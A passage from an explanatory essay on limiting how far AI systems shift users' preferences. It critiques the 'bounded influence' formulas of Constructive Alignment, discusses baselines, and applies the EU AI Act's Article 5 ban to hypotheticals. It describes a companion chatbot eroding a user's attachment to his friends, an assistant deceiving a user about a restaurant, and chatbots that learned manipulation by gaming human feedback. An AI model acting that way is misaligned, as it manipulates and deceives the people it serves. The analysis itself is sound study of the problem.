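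A cap avoids this because it rules out a larger shift, however many clicks that shift would bring. *Constructive Alignment* proposes a cap called *bounded influence*, which limits both the shift at each step and the cumulative total. Both limits are necessary if the first restricts how *fast* preferences can move. Suppose we measure how much Tom cares about his friends on a scale from 0 to 1, and he starts at 1. A chatbot that may lower this by at most 0.02 a week, relative to how he would have felt without it, can lower it by 50 × 0.02 = 1.0 in 50 weeks. Tom then no longer cares about his friends at all, though the chatbot never broke the weekly limit. If the total shift is also capped at 0.2, the chatbot has to stop after ten weeks at that rate.

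The proposal's formulas work differently from this description, however. With Δ(t) as the distance at time t between a person's expected preferences under the system and under the baseline, they require:

```
at every step:             Δ(t)  ≤  δ_max
over the whole period:     Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T)  ≤  B
```

The text calls δ_max the largest permitted "single-step shift", but the formula limits how far Tom is from the baseline at any time. With δ_max at 0.02, he could never be more than 0.02 away. The cumulative formula adds up these distances, so a constant shift of 0.02 lasting 50 weeks would use up a budget of 1.0 even though he had barely changed. With the same budget and no limit at each step, a steady drift of 0.02 a week would exceed the budget in the tenth week, when the sum would reach 1.1. A designer who wants to limit both speed and final distance should set a separate limit on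 each.

The formula also compares *average* preferences. If a recommender were equally likely to push a centrist to the far left or the far right, his expected position would stay in the centre and Δ would be zero. Averaging the sizes of the shifts, instead of the positions, would detect this influence.

Even with better formulas, a cap applies to good and bad changes alike. It limits a therapist's chatbot that helps someone out of an addiction as much as one that creates an addiction. *Constructive Alignment* recognises that intervention may be right in such cases, and adds other constraints, including one against increasing the factual errors on which people's preferences depend. This constraint would rule out confirming a man's false belief that he is under surveillance, but would help Tom less, because he may have no false beliefs about his friends. The paper presents its formulas as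 a sketch and leaves open how to measure preferences and where to set the limits. Developers could still use the idea now as a warning system by investigating any product whose users change unusually fast.

### How the person would have changed anyway

People change without help from any AI system, so all these designs depend on comparison with a baseline. Bounded influence makes the baseline explicit, since Δ is a distance from it. In uninfluenceable learning, the baseline is the default that defines what the agent would have learned. Carroll and colleagues define influence as a difference from how a person's reward function would have developed if the system had done nothing. Without that comparison, a developer who shortens the horizon can't tell whether the remaining changes in users come from the system. An assistance game's baseline is the assumption that people's preferences never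 change, which is usually false.

Choosing a baseline for influence raises the same difficulties as choosing one for harm, and the baseline is also hard to measure in practice. A company can withhold a feed from some randomly chosen users and see how they change, but those users still talk to friends who see the feed, and may use a competitor's feed instead. A two-year trial of a companion chatbot would be slow, and it would show how people like Tom change on average, not how Tom would have changed without the chatbot. *Constructive Alignment* suggests that an educational system could be compared with a human tutor. This is more sensible than comparing it with no teaching, but it makes the measurement depend on a view about what good influence is.

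### The European ban on manipulative techniques

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, prohibits certain methods of changing people when they cause serious harm, but does not limit how much a system may change them. The ban, in Article 5(1)(a), has applied since 2 February 2025. A practice must meet every element of the ban to fall under it, though other laws may still forbid practices that do not.

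| Element | What the Act requires | Tom's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| System | Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it | Met |
| Technique | It works beneath the person's consciousness, or is purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Perhaps met if it makes him feel guilty for logging off, but not if it is only good company |
| Distortion | The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | Disputable, since he knows what he is talking to |
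| Changed decision | The person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken | Depends on whether he would have lost touch with his friends anyway |
| Harm | Significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Uncertain |

The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 interpret the word "purposefully" broadly. Under them, a system may fall under the ban because it learned manipulative techniques from its training data or by gaming human feedback, even if its provider never intended this. That includes the kind of behaviour that Williams and colleagues produced in their chatbots. Under the Act, the effect of a technique counts as well as its aim, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that a company wanted its users to be worse off, but would still have to identify a technique and show what it did.

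The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and leaves people able to decide for themselves. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. This ban requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique.

Since August 2025, authorities have been able to fine companies up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking these bans. No authority seems to have announced a fine for manipulation under Article 5 yet, so it is hard to say how much impairment or harm would count as a violation.

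The Act does not require the person to regret anything, or even notice the harm. The Commission's guidelines cover physical, psychological and financial harm, and list severity, duration and reversibility among the factors for assessing it. If a chatbot manipulated a man into giving away his savings, he would have suffered financial harm even if he was still delighted with the chatbot. The same should hold for a woman whom a chatbot persuaded to stop taking her medicine. In both cases an outsider can establish the harm from bank statements or medical records.

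The ban much less clearly covers people whose only loss is in what they care about. Tom is healthy, solvent and happy, but he has lost interest in his friends. An authority could argue that dependence on a chatbot is psychological harm, and might succeed if he became distressed whenever he couldn't use it. Otherwise it would have to argue that losing interest in his friends is itself a significant harm, which would mean taking a side between theories of well-being. The ban would not apply to Alice. Her assistant deceived her about the burger bar and changed her decision, but a healthy dinner is not a significant harm.

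People who don't regret what happened are also unlikely to complain. The Act partly allows for this, because anyone with grounds to think a company has broken it can complain to the authorities. Tom's sister or one of his old friends could do so. They would know he had stopped writing, but they probably wouldn't have access to the conversations that might show why.
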